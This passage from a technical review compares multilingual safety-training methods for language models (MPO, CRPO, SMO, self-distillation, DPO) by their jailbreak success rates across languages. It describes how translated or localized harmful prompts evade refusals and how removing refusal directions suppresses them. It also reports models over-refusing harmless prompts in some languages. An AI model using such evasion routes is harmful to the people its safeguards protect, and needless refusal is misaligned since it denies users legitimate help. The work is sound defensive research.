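|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLO, original 2025 experiment | 70.4 | 56.4 | 77.8 | 83.0 | – |
| CLO, 2026 rerun | 58.1 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 |
| DPO within each language, 2026 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| CRPO, 2026 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 |

In the rerun, CLO's Swahili result fell from the best in its row to below 50%. One reason may be that GPT-5's translations made imitation a stronger competitor than M2M100's had. But CLO also scored much worse on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that doesn't involve a competitor. Llama-3-8B with CLO got 58.7% of the Indonesian questions right in the original experiment and 35.1% in the rerun, and guessing would give 25%. The two experiments used different training data and test formats, so the cause is unclear, but CLO's gains evidently depend a lot on the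 setup.

CRPO did best in every language in this model, but with Llama-2-7B it won only 43.7% of comparisons in Swahili and 36.8% in Bengali, so imitation alone was better. Ranking four responses does not guarantee a gain, since PRO, which also learns from ranked lists, won only 11.4% of comparisons in Swahili with Llama-3-8B.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also checked whether training made the good responses more likely or only made the bad ones less likely, which the MPO loss does not determine. On pairs kept out of training, CRPO widened the difference in likelihood between good and bad responses and made the good response more likely. DPO within each language widened the difference less and left the good response's likelihood almost unchanged.

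With safety data, CRPO would rank a safe English response above an unsafe Swahili one. This is sensible because a refusal in the wrong language is better than harmful help in the right one. The loss would also train the model to prefer an unsafe Swahili response to an unsafe English one. That preference doesn't improve safety, but this pair has one of the smaller weights.

### Matching distances between hidden states

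SMO, the method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026), starts from the hidden states that a model computes for prompts instead of comparing responses. The hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts are far apart in English but closer together in low-resource languages. How far a language's separation falls short of English correlates strongly with the attack success rate (ASR).

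Suppose a harmful English prompt is 8 units from the region of harmless prompts, and its Swahili translation is 3 units away. The difference of 5 is the spatial margin gap for that example. SMO uses this gap as its training signal, much as MPO uses the difference between two safety margins. Since the distance describes a prompt, the lengths of the refusal and the harmful answer do not affect it, but a mistranslation could.

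The researchers tested SMO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In low-resource languages, the attack success rate fell to near zero, often exactly zero, while general performance across languages remained strong. With MPO, Qwen2.5's average attack success rate on MultiJail was still about 30%, so a result near zero on comparable prompts would be a large improvement.

The explanation behind SMO is more disputed than its results. Aziz and colleagues argue that low-resource languages do not have a separation problem, because the harmfulness direction they used still separated harmful from harmless prompts in those languages. They also built a classifier from ten such directions and adjusted it with a few examples from the target language. It matched or outperformed OMNIGuard, a safety classifier with more capacity.

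The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of this disagreement. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a classifier on English hidden states and tested it in other languages, first with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts and then with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation:

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
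|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The separation in low-resource languages looks almost as good as in French with ordinary prompts, which fits the view of Aziz and colleagues, but it is much weaker with the harder prompts, which fits the reasoning behind SMO.

Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. The two kinds had similar hidden states within each language, but both were only weakly connected to the English safety signal. This complicates any method that copies English distances. Better or more natural wording would therefore probably not close the gap without further training.

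Either explanation could account for SMO's low ASR. If harmful Swahili prompts are too close to harmless ones, moving them further away solves the problem directly. If they are already separate but fall short of the point where the model refuses, moving them further in the same direction could make it refuse. Distance and response preferences also seem to change together. MPO trains on the likelihood of responses, but Zhao and colleagues found that it also made safe and unsafe responses easier to tell apart in Swahili hidden states.

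The harder prompts also matter for training. If SMO trained a model only on harmful and obviously harmless requests, it could increase the distance between them without teaching the model where borderline requests belong. In Amharic, where the English classifier could barely separate these cases, the model might then refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects along with the harmful ones.

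## Does the target have to be English?

MPO, LIDR and the methods related to them all take English as the standard. For MPO, the case for doing so consists of four claims:

1. The model's English safety margin reflects good safety behavior.
2. A language that reaches the same margin becomes about as safe as English.
3. The English margin on each example is a better target than one number for all examples.
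4. What the model refuses in English is what it should refuse in every language.

One of these claims can be false even if another is true. For example, a model could be very safe in English, but using a single well-chosen number as the target for its other languages could still work as well as using its English margins.

### How safe models are in English

*One Anchor for All* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, gives the usual reason for choosing English, that safety training data in English is stronger, easier to get and generally of higher quality. Its method tunes only the neurons that matter most for safety. It also compares each language with English because the set of neurons that matter in every language at once shrinks with each language added.

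The first claim mostly holds for the models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 have their lowest attack success rates (ASRs) in English, while Qwen2.5 has a slightly lower ASR in Chinese than in English on MultiJail.

Larger and newer models are less uniform. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 harmful English requests in HarmBench, a public test set. They replaced the harmful terms with placeholders, translated the resulting templates, and filled the placeholders again in each language. Their ASR counts only harmful answers:

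| Model | English originals | Average over translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |

English would be a sensible target for Olmo but a poor one for Llama-3.3, which is most vulnerable in English. The best choice also depends on the prompts used. On a second set, Gemma-4 had a lower attack success rate in English (0.8%) than in translation (3.2%).

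In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues compared English and Korean versions of adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. On prompts without local references, 12 of 14 models gave less harmful responses in Korean. However, red-teamers had refined the prompts' jailbreak tactics in English against American models, and translation may have weakened those tactics.

When the researchers removed the tactics and asked for the harmful content directly, five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average, but five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. MPO trains open models on plain harmful requests, so English still looks like a better anchor than Korean in its setting. Models also refused harmless prompts more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. A low ASR may therefore reflect general caution, so it is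 a weak reason on its own to choose an anchor.

The choice of source language may matter less than how safe the model is in that language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied refusal directions in Qwen2.5-14B. These directions separate harmful from harmless prompts, as the harmfulness direction of Aziz and colleagues does, and removing one from the hidden states suppresses refusals. Before any removal, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

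Removing the direction derived from Belarusian raised compliance in English to 93%, almost as much as removing the English direction did. Removing the Bashkir and Tajik directions raised it to only 6% and 33%, respectively. This suggests that another language could replace English if its safeguards partly worked, but not if it had almost none. The evidence about training is indirect, since the experiment removed refusals instead of teaching them.

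### Equal margins and unequal safety

In one experiment with Llama-3.1, Zhao and colleagues replaced every English margin with 1.58, the average English margin in the training data, so every training pair had the same target in every language. After training, the model failed on 44 of MultiJail's 315 Swahili prompts, 20 of its Bengali prompts, 19 Korean, 4 Chinese and 1 Arabic.

Before training, the ASR ranged from 16.8% in Arabic to 52.4% in Korean. The languages ended up much closer together, but sharing a target did not make them equally safe. Part of the remaining difference could come from training that stopped short of the target in some languages, and part from invalid responses. Reporting each language's final margin alongside its harmful and invalid responses would show how much safety still varies between languages with the same margin.

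Tokenization is another reason to doubt the second claim, because the same margin per token adds up to a larger total margin in a language that needs more tokens. *CAPO* (2025), a method for multilingual preference data, leaves out SimPO's division by length because the division unfairly penalizes languages that need more tokens. MPO cannot simply do the same, because it became much less safe without the division.

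Making a model equally safe in two languages can also reduce its usefulness more in one than in the other. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety alignment. Alignment improved safety nearly as much in Chinese as in English, but in most models it reduced usefulness more in Chinese. A developer who weighs safety against usefulness might therefore want a different target for each language.

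MPO's results in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 say little about equal margins, because the target there was only two thirds of the anchor's margin.

### One number in place of the English margins

The run with 1.58 belonged to a series in which Zhao and colleagues tried constants from 0.1 to 20. They also replaced the English margins with those of Arabic, Bengali or Swahili. The table orders all these runs on Llama-3.1 by the average size of the target and gives average scores on both tests:

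| Source of the target | Average target | MultiJail ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 31.91% | 5.17 |
| Bengali margins | 0.04 | 58.20% | – |
| Swahili margins | 0.05 | 44.50% | – |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.91% | 4.82 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 21.17% | 5.09 |
| Arabic margins | 0.60 | 16.99% | – |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.20% | 4.99 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.13% | 5.17 |
| English margins (normal MPO) | 1.58 | 5.98% | 5.25 |
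| Constant | 2.0 | 2.12% | 4.47 |
| Constant | 5.0 | 3.23% | 4.69 |
| Constant | 10.0 | 2.43% | 4.16 |
| Constant | 20.0 | 3.39% | 4.65 |

Using the constant 1.58 as the target cut the ASR from 31.91% to 5.13%, slightly below the result with the English margins. These numbers don't support the researchers' claim that the constant "yields limited gains", or their conclusion that a separate target for each example works better.

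The two results are even closer than they appear in the table. MPO's published scores for the six languages average 5.50%, not the 5.98% that the paper gives. In total, the model failed on 104 of 1,890 prompts with the English margins and on 97 with the constant. The English margins did better in English, Chinese, Korean and Swahili, and the constant in Arabic and Bengali.

On MT-Bench, the English margins lead by 0.08 points. They are ahead by 0.36 in Arabic and 0.26 in Korean but slightly behind in Bengali and Swahili. The 0.08 difference is hard to interpret because the scores for large constants vary by several tenths without a clear pattern. Several runs of each version would show whether the English margins preserve general ability better.

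Very small targets made the model less safe than it was before training, because the squared error pulled larger margins down toward the target. With a constant target of 0.1, the Arabic ASR rose from 16.8% to 63.4%. Swahili's average margin started at 0.05, already below that target, yet its ASR rose from 37.8% to 85.1%. Some Swahili pairs probably started with margins well above the average, and lowering margins in the other languages could have affected Swahili too.

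Targets of 2.0 and above made the model safer than normal MPO but worse at conversation, which the researchers attribute to excessive changes in its parameters. The average English margin may be a useful first guess because a developer can measure it before training, and in Llama-3.1 it happened to lie between a constant at which the model refused fewer harmful requests (1.0) and one that damaged conversation (2.0). This evidence comes from a single model.

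### What a separate target for each example could add

There are reasons to expect separate targets to help somewhat. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes a method that raises the target for pairs with a large reward gap and lowers it for pairs with a small one, because a small gap may indicate noise. MPO similarly sets a lower target when the English margin is small, which might happen if the "safe" response is evasive or the "unsafe" one is fairly harmless.

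These experiments were unlikely to reveal this benefit of MPO. The training data had only 100 English pairs, each contrasting a refusal with an unsafe answer, so few were likely to be ambiguous. Separate targets could matter more with thousands of pairs of mixed quality.

*CAPO* gives less weight to pairs with a small margin in the language being trained, to avoid learning from unreliable preferences. MPO gives such pairs more weight if their English margin is large. MPO's weighting makes sense if the margin is small because the model is unsafe in that language, but not if it is small because of a bad translation.

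English margins may also be a poor guide to which requests are hard to answer safely in another language. Zhang and colleagues estimated how hard it was for models to respond safely to each prompt in each language. After they accounted for each language's overall difference from English, 44% of the prompts were still harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps clustered in topics such as theft, property crime and weapons, while prompts about discrimination tended to have smaller gaps.

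MPO makes larger updates where the model is unusually weak, such as on a Swahili question about theft, but the target still depends on the model's margin on the English version of the question. If a prompt needs a larger margin in Swahili than in English to produce a reliable refusal, MPO cannot detect that.

### Separating the language from the size of the target

Zhao and colleagues take the poor results with Arabic, Bengali and Swahili margins as evidence that English gives a more reliable signal. A simpler explanation is that the other languages' margins were too small. Arabic margins average 0.60, and training toward them gave an ASR of 16.99%, between the results for constant targets of 0.5 and 1.0. Bengali margins average 0.04, and training toward them did about as badly as using a constant target of 0.1.

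Arabic worked much worse than English as the anchor, even though Llama-3.1 was already almost as safe in Arabic, with a MultiJail ASR of 16.8% compared with 14.6% in English. The anchor's good behavior therefore doesn't seem to be what matters. The obvious difference is that the Arabic margin is less than half as large.

The average size of the margin does not fully explain the results. Swahili and Bengali have almost the same average margin, but the Swahili anchor gave an ASR almost 14 points lower than the Bengali one. Either the pattern of margins across examples also matters, or results vary this much from run to run.

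The existing tests cannot separate these explanations, because a new anchor changes both the average size of the targets and their pattern across examples. A better experiment would compare normal MPO with these versions:

- **Enlarged Arabic margins.** Multiplying each Arabic margin by about 2.6 would raise the average to 1.58 and keep the Arabic pattern.
- **Reduced English margins.** Dividing each English margin by 2.6 would lower the average to 0.60 and keep the English pattern.
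- **Shuffled English margins.** Assigning each margin to a random example would keep the average and the spread but break the link between a target and its example.

If enlarged Arabic margins worked as well as English ones, English would have no special value as a source. If shuffling the English margins made no difference, they would carry no useful information about individual examples. Reducing the English margins to the same average as the Arabic ones would show whether the English pattern works better.

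The researchers would have to change the targets directly and keep $\beta$ fixed, because changing $\beta$ also changes the size of the gradient. They should also keep the retention term on English prompts in every version. In MPO's formula, that term uses prompts in the anchor language, so changing the anchor could also change which hidden states training protects. They would also need several random seeds, because some of the existing results are so close.

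### Chinese or English

Qwen2.5 offers a fairer comparison of two anchors, because its average margins in English and Chinese are nearly equal (1.87 and 1.81). Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each. Qin and colleagues made the same comparison in Qwen3-8B with self-distillation, their teacher-and-student method. The table shows average ASRs:

| Method and model | Test set | Chinese anchor | English anchor |
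|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 30.32% | 35.61% |
| MPO, Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench-X | 18.24% | 22.98% |
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 10.74% | 9.90% |
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.79% | 6.54% |

With MPO, using Chinese as the anchor gave a lower ASR than using English in all six MultiJail languages, with the largest difference in Bengali (53.7% against 64.4%). This is the best evidence that the choice of anchor matters apart from the size of its margin. Chinese was also slightly safer than English on MultiJail before training, which fits the idea that the best anchor is the language in which the model is safest. The retention term could be another cause if it protected Chinese hidden states in one run and English ones in the other.

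The choice also affects how MPO compares with other methods on this model. MPO had the lowest average ASR on MultiJail with Chinese as the anchor, but with English it did worse than four of the nine competing methods, including plain imitation of safe responses (35.24%) and R-DPO (33.18%), a variant of DPO that penalizes length.

With self-distillation, English did better as the anchor language, by less than a point on MultiJail and about two points on PKU-SafeRLHF. A second version of the method, which trains on the student's own answers, also did slightly better with English. Because the teacher has to reason in the anchor language before it answers, its reasoning ability in that language may matter as much as its safety there. That could explain why English did better with this method, although the two studies also used different models and training data.

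Qin and colleagues suggest choosing the anchor from the languages that dominate a model's pretraining. For Qwen models, both Chinese and English qualify, so a developer would have to try each.

### Whose rules the English standard carries

Even a perfect transfer would give other languages only the refusals the model already makes in English. Zhao and colleagues defend using English as the target by arguing that safety rules are universal. They note that OpenAI and Meta expect users in every region to follow the same guidelines. They say they do not aim to impose one culture's standards on others, and they leave differences in cultural values to future work.

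This defense is convincing for requests such as how to build a bomb, where the same rule applies everywhere. But a universal rule can also apply to cases that are missing from English data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, produced answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe for people. The rule against dangerous advice is the same in Hausa and English, but a translated English dataset is unlikely to include those products.

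*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites earlier work by Aakanksha and colleagues that makes a similar distinction. They collected harmful prompts in several languages and separated harms shared across the world from harms specific to one place.

Neuwinger and colleagues used their templates to test how often translated prompts miss a failure. They filled each template either with generic harmful terms or with real local groups, institutions and events. With the rest of the wording unchanged, the two kinds of prompt succeeded about equally often, but often on different requests. Both kinds succeeded on fewer than half of the requests where at least one did. Of the requests where only one kind succeeded, about 45% needed the local terms. Testing only translated prompts would therefore miss many failures, even though local prompts are no more dangerous on average.

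In Korean, the effect of local content depends on how researchers create it. When Lee and colleagues replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones in English prompts, all 14 models gave less harmful responses, by about 4 points on average. They cite two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, with the opposite result. They attribute the difference from KSAFE-MM partly to its new questions about sensitive Korean history and society, and partly to its images. This suggests that English standards transfer better to a familiar crime with Korean names than to a harm without an American counterpart.

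The internal evidence is also mixed. Oppong and colleagues found that culturally adapted prompts usually produced a weaker English refusal signal than literal translations did in Hausa and Twi, but a stronger one in Amharic in Qwen2.5. Nearly all of these signals were very weak, so cultural content is probably not the main reason for the failures in those languages.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe two safety classifiers that benefited from training on local data. On non-English tests, CultureGuard, which covers nine languages, outperformed classifiers trained on translated English data. The developers of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that simply adding translated data made it worse. Both systems label text rather than answer users, so the results may not fully apply to a chat model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which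 annotators judge responses within their own cultures and developers then fine-tune a model on those judgments.

MPO's tests could not have detected this problem, because they use only English prompts and their translations, and the judge evaluates English versions of the responses. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that language models used as judges in 28 languages had trouble recognizing harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions and bias. An MPO-trained model could have a very low ASR on MPO's tests and still give the dangerous Hausa advice.

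MPO does not require prompts that originate in English. Hausa speakers could write the preference pairs, and a translator could produce the English versions. But the target would then depend on whether the model can identify toxic Hausa products from English text. If it can't, its English margin could be small or even negative, and MPO would train the Hausa margin toward that value.

A constant target would avoid this problem, because each pair would need only text in the local language and a label from someone who knows the culture. The result with a target of 1.58 suggests that this could work nearly as well for ordinary harmful requests, but nobody has tested it on local ones.

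Ordinary preference training doesn't need an English target either. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safe responses and then with DPO, using data in 44 languages that included localized prompts. Its average attack success rate on their HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, but its accuracy on grade-school math also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. All the data came from English prompts, so English examples still determined which kinds of harm the model learned to refuse, even though local terms changed the details of the requests.

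## Safety results in trained and held-out languages

In the first tests of MPO, Zhao and colleagues trained each model on English and six other languages, then tested it in the same seven. The test prompts were new because they came from collections other than PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training pairs. But these tests don't show whether the gains extend to held-out languages, which are absent from the safety training data. In a 2026 rerun that tested six held-out languages, MPO's results were much less consistent.

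### Results in the trained languages

Zhao and colleagues compared MPO with nine other methods, all trained on the same 700 pairs. They were imitation of safe responses, DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, R-DPO and three methods not yet described here:

- **KTO** learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so it needs no pairs.
- **CPO** drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred response.
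- **rDPO**, despite its name, is unrelated to R-DPO. It changes the DPO loss to tolerate some mislabeled pairs.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on each test set, along with the best result among the nine competitors:

| Model and test | Untrained | MPO | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.91% | 5.98% | 11.48% (ORPO) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-X | 20.86% | 2.27% | 3.51% (ORPO) |
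| Llama-3.1-8B, CSRT | 18.10% | 1.59% | 3.49% (IPO) |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.95% | 6.77% | 8.78% (ORPO) |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-X | 3.71% | 1.97% | 2.57% (ORPO) |
| Gemma-2-9B, CSRT | 4.76% | 1.90% | 4.78% (KTO) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 37.62% | 30.32% | 33.18% (R-DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench-X | 25.26% | 18.24% | 23.48% (imitation) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CSRT | 34.60% | 26.35% | 30.16% (ORPO) |

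MPO had the lowest failure rate in all nine rows, using Chinese as the anchor language for Qwen2.5. Its lead is clearest in Llama-3.1, where it removed more than four fifths of the failures on MultiJail. Gemma-2 was much safer to begin with, and there MPO had about 38 fewer failures than ORPO in 1,890 responses.

The average for Llama-3.1 hides large differences between languages:

| Language | Untrained | DPO | ORPO | MPO |
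|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60% | 6.35% | 9.52% | 2.22% |
| Chinese | 20.32% | 3.17% | 2.86% | 0.95% |
| Korean | 52.38% | 15.87% | 15.24% | 4.76% |
| Arabic | 16.83% | 2.54% | 1.27% | 1.90% |
| Bengali | 49.52% | 22.86% | 18.73% | 12.38% |
| Swahili | 37.78% | 37.14% | 21.27% | 10.79% |

In Arabic and Chinese, all three methods nearly eliminated the failures. MPO's advantage comes mainly from Korean, Bengali and especially Swahili. DPO hardly changed the failure rate in Swahili, and seven of the nine competitors raised it, even though their training data included Swahili.

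The competing methods look better on AdvBench-X, where seven of the nine made Llama-3.1 safer in Swahili and DPO cut the rate from 48.56% to 18.23%. MPO still did best, at 5.37%. Judging by MultiJail alone would therefore exaggerate how badly ordinary preference training works in Swahili.

MPO had limited success on Qwen2.5. On MultiJail, it lowered the model's Swahili rate only from 98.10% to 92.38%, a difference of 18 out of 315 prompts, although no competing method lowered it at all. The Bengali rate fell from 73.02% to 53.65%. The average for the four other languages fell from 13.7% to 9.0%, close to R-DPO's 10.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results to the model's poor basic ability in Bengali and Swahili.

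CSRT comes closest to a held-out test in these experiments. Its prompts mix up to ten languages, and MPO trained on only seven, so a ten-language prompt includes at least three that were not in the training data. On Gemma-2, MPO cut the rate by more than half, while all nine competitors ended slightly above the untrained model. But a mixed prompt may contain English or Chinese words that are enough to trigger a refusal, so success on CSRT doesn't show that a model would refuse the same request written entirely in Thai or Javanese.

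### Other methods that transfer ability between languages

The nine competitors were not designed to carry ability from one language to another. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested three methods that were, again on Llama-3.1 and MultiJail:

| Method | What it does | Average ASR | Swahili ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 31.91% | 37.78% |
| SDRRL | Trains on the model's own answers from a stronger language | 12.43% | 21.59% |
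| CLA | Pulls the hidden states of translated sentences together | 30.24% | 55.56% |
| LENS | Aligns one part of the hidden states with English and keeps another part specific to each language | 49.77% | 80.32% |
| MPO | Matches English safety margins | 5.98% | 10.79% |

Bringing a language's hidden states closer to English was not enough to transfer refusals, and LENS left the model much less safe. SDRRL did better, probably because it trains the model on whole responses, which can include refusals. SDRRL, CLA and LENS were designed to improve general multilingual ability rather than safety, so the comparison favors MPO.

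Zhao and colleagues also applied MPO to Aya-101, a model built to cover 101 languages, with English as the anchor. The attack success rate on AdvBench-X fell in all seven languages, and in Arabic it dropped from 20.32% to 9.81%. MPO can therefore work on models that aren't trained mostly on English. The researchers lacked the computing power to test models with 32 billion parameters or more, so they leave open whether MPO keeps its advantage at that size.

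### Translation quality and the amount of data

To vary the quality of the training data, Zhao and colleagues replaced Google Translate with three sizes of NLLB, Meta's open translation model (600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters). Larger versions generally translate more accurately. MPO had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) with all three, while the other methods' results varied considerably with the translator and were unstable even with the largest one.

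This fits how MPO sets its targets, which come from the English pairs and don't depend on the translator. However, the experiment varied only the translations, so it did not test the effect of worse English responses.

More data brought little benefit. Every method improved more slowly as the number of pairs per language grew, and some competing methods became less safe with very large datasets, while MPO stayed fairly stable. A few hundred pairs may therefore be enough for MPO, and the size of the dataset can affect which method looks best.

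### A rerun with six held-out languages

Qin and colleagues reran MPO and other methods to compare them with their own teacher-and-student method, multilingual self-distillation (MSD). They took their training prompts from the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali versions of XSafety, a set of 2,800 safety-related queries with professionally checked translations. They tested the models in those four languages and six held-out ones: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

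The table gives average ASRs on MultiJail, calculated from the published results for each language. The last column leaves out Swahili. MSD here means the version that trains on the student's own answers.

| Model and method | Four trained languages | Six held-out languages | Held-out without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, untrained | 14.0% | 24.4% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 6.2% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
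| rDPO | 5.3% | 18.0% | 2.3% |
| MPO | 8.2% | 19.3% | 11.9% |
| MSD | 3.4% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 13.7% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| DPO | 9.8% | 26.0% | 12.3% |
| rDPO | 10.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| MPO | 4.9% | 17.5% | 6.5% |
| MSD | 2.2% | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| **Llama-2-7B**, untrained | 23.3% | 21.2% | 19.0% |
| DPO | 18.7% | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| rDPO | 19.0% | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| MPO | 20.8% | 18.9% | 17.4% |
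| MSD | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| **Llama-3-8B**, untrained | 9.7% | 28.9% | 20.8% |
| DPO | 3.3% | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| rDPO | 2.9% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| MPO | 11.5% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| MSD | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

MPO lowered the average rate for the six held-out languages in all four models, so its effect extends to languages outside the training data. But it clearly beat DPO only in Qwen3, the newest model. With Swahili excluded, MPO roughly halved Qwen3's held-out average, while DPO barely changed it. In the other three models, the two methods had nearly the same held-out average.

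In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, that similarity comes from Swahili. MPO cut the Swahili rate from 99.05% to 56.51% in Qwen2.5 and from 69.52% to 14.92% in Llama-3, whereas DPO cut it only to 97.46% and 53.33%. In the other five held-out languages, MPO's rate was about three times DPO's in both models, and MPO left Qwen2.5 less safe than before training.

When the Qwen models fail in Swahili, their responses are often invalid rather than harmful, so part of MPO's gain could come from more coherent Swahili.

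Several individual languages became less safe on MultiJail after MPO training:

| Model | Language | Untrained | MPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Javanese (held out) | 15.56% | 31.43% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Thai (held out) | 6.67% | 13.33% | 2.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Javanese (held out) | 19.68% | 22.86% | 23.17% |
| Llama-3-8B | Thai (held out) | 10.79% | 14.92% | 1.90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bengali (trained) | 13.97% | 22.22% | 1.59% |
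| Llama-3-8B | English (anchor) | 2.54% | 5.40% | 1.59% |

The increase for Javanese in Qwen3 is only 10 of 315 prompts and could be due to chance. The doubling of the Thai and Javanese rates in Qwen2.5 is harder to dismiss. The Bengali result in Llama-3 is also harder to dismiss, because MPO was supposed to make the model safer in Bengali.

### A second test set gives a different ranking

The rerun also used 500 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which GPT-4o translated from English into the nine other languages. MPO did much better on these. The table shows averages over all ten languages:

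| Model | MultiJail: untrained | MultiJail: DPO | MultiJail: MPO | PKU-SafeRLHF: untrained | PKU-SafeRLHF: DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF: MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 22.1% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 21.9% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 4.4% |

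MPO had a higher average rate than DPO in three of the four models on MultiJail but in only one on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the increases in individual languages on MultiJail also did not recur on PKU-SafeRLHF. In Llama-3, the PKU-SafeRLHF rate fell from 15.4% to 7.4% for Bengali and from 9.0% to 3.8% for Thai. In Qwen3, it fell from 18.0% to 7.4% for Javanese. The clearest exception is Thai in Qwen2.5, where MPO raised the rate on both sets, from 7.0% to 11.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rates for English in Llama-3 and Javanese in Llama-2 also rose on both sets, but by only 0.2 and 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF.

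The choice of judge matters less, though it can change the order of methods with similar scores. Qin and colleagues had the newer models GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 classify the PKU-SafeRLHF responses that GPT-4o had already judged. For Qwen3, all three judges put MPO's rate between 9 and 10 percentage points below DPO's. For Llama-3, GPT-4o rated MPO safer than rDPO (4.38% against 6.44%), but GPT-5.5 (2.38% against 1.41%) and GLM-5.2 (4.65% against 3.70%) reversed the order.

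Five human annotators also checked 1,956 responses from the MSD-trained models and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. They read English machine translations, so they could not check whether the translation had changed a response's meaning. They did not check responses from the MPO-trained models.

### Possible reasons for the weaker results

Besides using different languages, the rerun used preference pairs written by GPT-4o, whereas each model wrote its own refusals for the original pairs.

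This may have lowered MPO's targets, because a model's English margin is probably smaller when the refusal is not in its own words. Small targets worked badly in the earlier tests that used constant targets.

The Arabic and English pairs for a query were also probably not translations of each other. MPO would then have trained the margin between two Arabic texts toward the margin between two different English ones. If the Arabic margin was larger, MPO would have lowered it, whereas DPO never lowers a preference in this way.

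Low targets could explain why Llama-3 became less safe in English and Bengali on MultiJail, but they fit less well with its good results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where MPO had the lowest average of any method except MSD. Publishing the English margins on GPT-4o's pairs would show whether the targets were low.

One experiment supports the idea that MPO is sensitive to the author of the pairs. Qin and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open model, write the responses in place of GPT-4o, then trained Qwen3-8B on them. These are the average ASRs on PKU-SafeRLHF:

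| Method | Responses by GPT-4o | Responses by Qwen3-32B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 19.00% | 21.45% | 2.45 points |
| DPO | 18.90% | 21.28% | 2.38 points |
| MPO | 9.08% | 13.04% | 3.96 points |

MPO still had the lowest rate, but it worsened the most. This limits the earlier finding that MPO tolerates poor data. Changing the author of the responses, unlike changing the translator, alters the English responses and therefore MPO's target.

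DPO may also have been better trained in the rerun than in the original study. Zhao and colleagues originally trained every method on 100 pairs per language, with learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶. XSafety has 28 times as many queries per language, and Qin and colleagues tried learning rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the rerun. DPO lowered Qwen2.5's average MultiJail rate by 1.6 points in the original study and by 6.1 points in the rerun. Some of MPO's original lead could therefore be due to how little training its competitors received.

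However, the stronger rDPO training that made Llama-3 so safe also cut its score on a general-knowledge test by more than half.

Qin and colleagues may not have run MPO at its best settings. Zhao and colleagues found that a batch size of 8 worked best for all methods, but Qin and colleagues tried 16 and 32. The search they describe also covers learning rate, but not $\beta$, which sets MPO's target.

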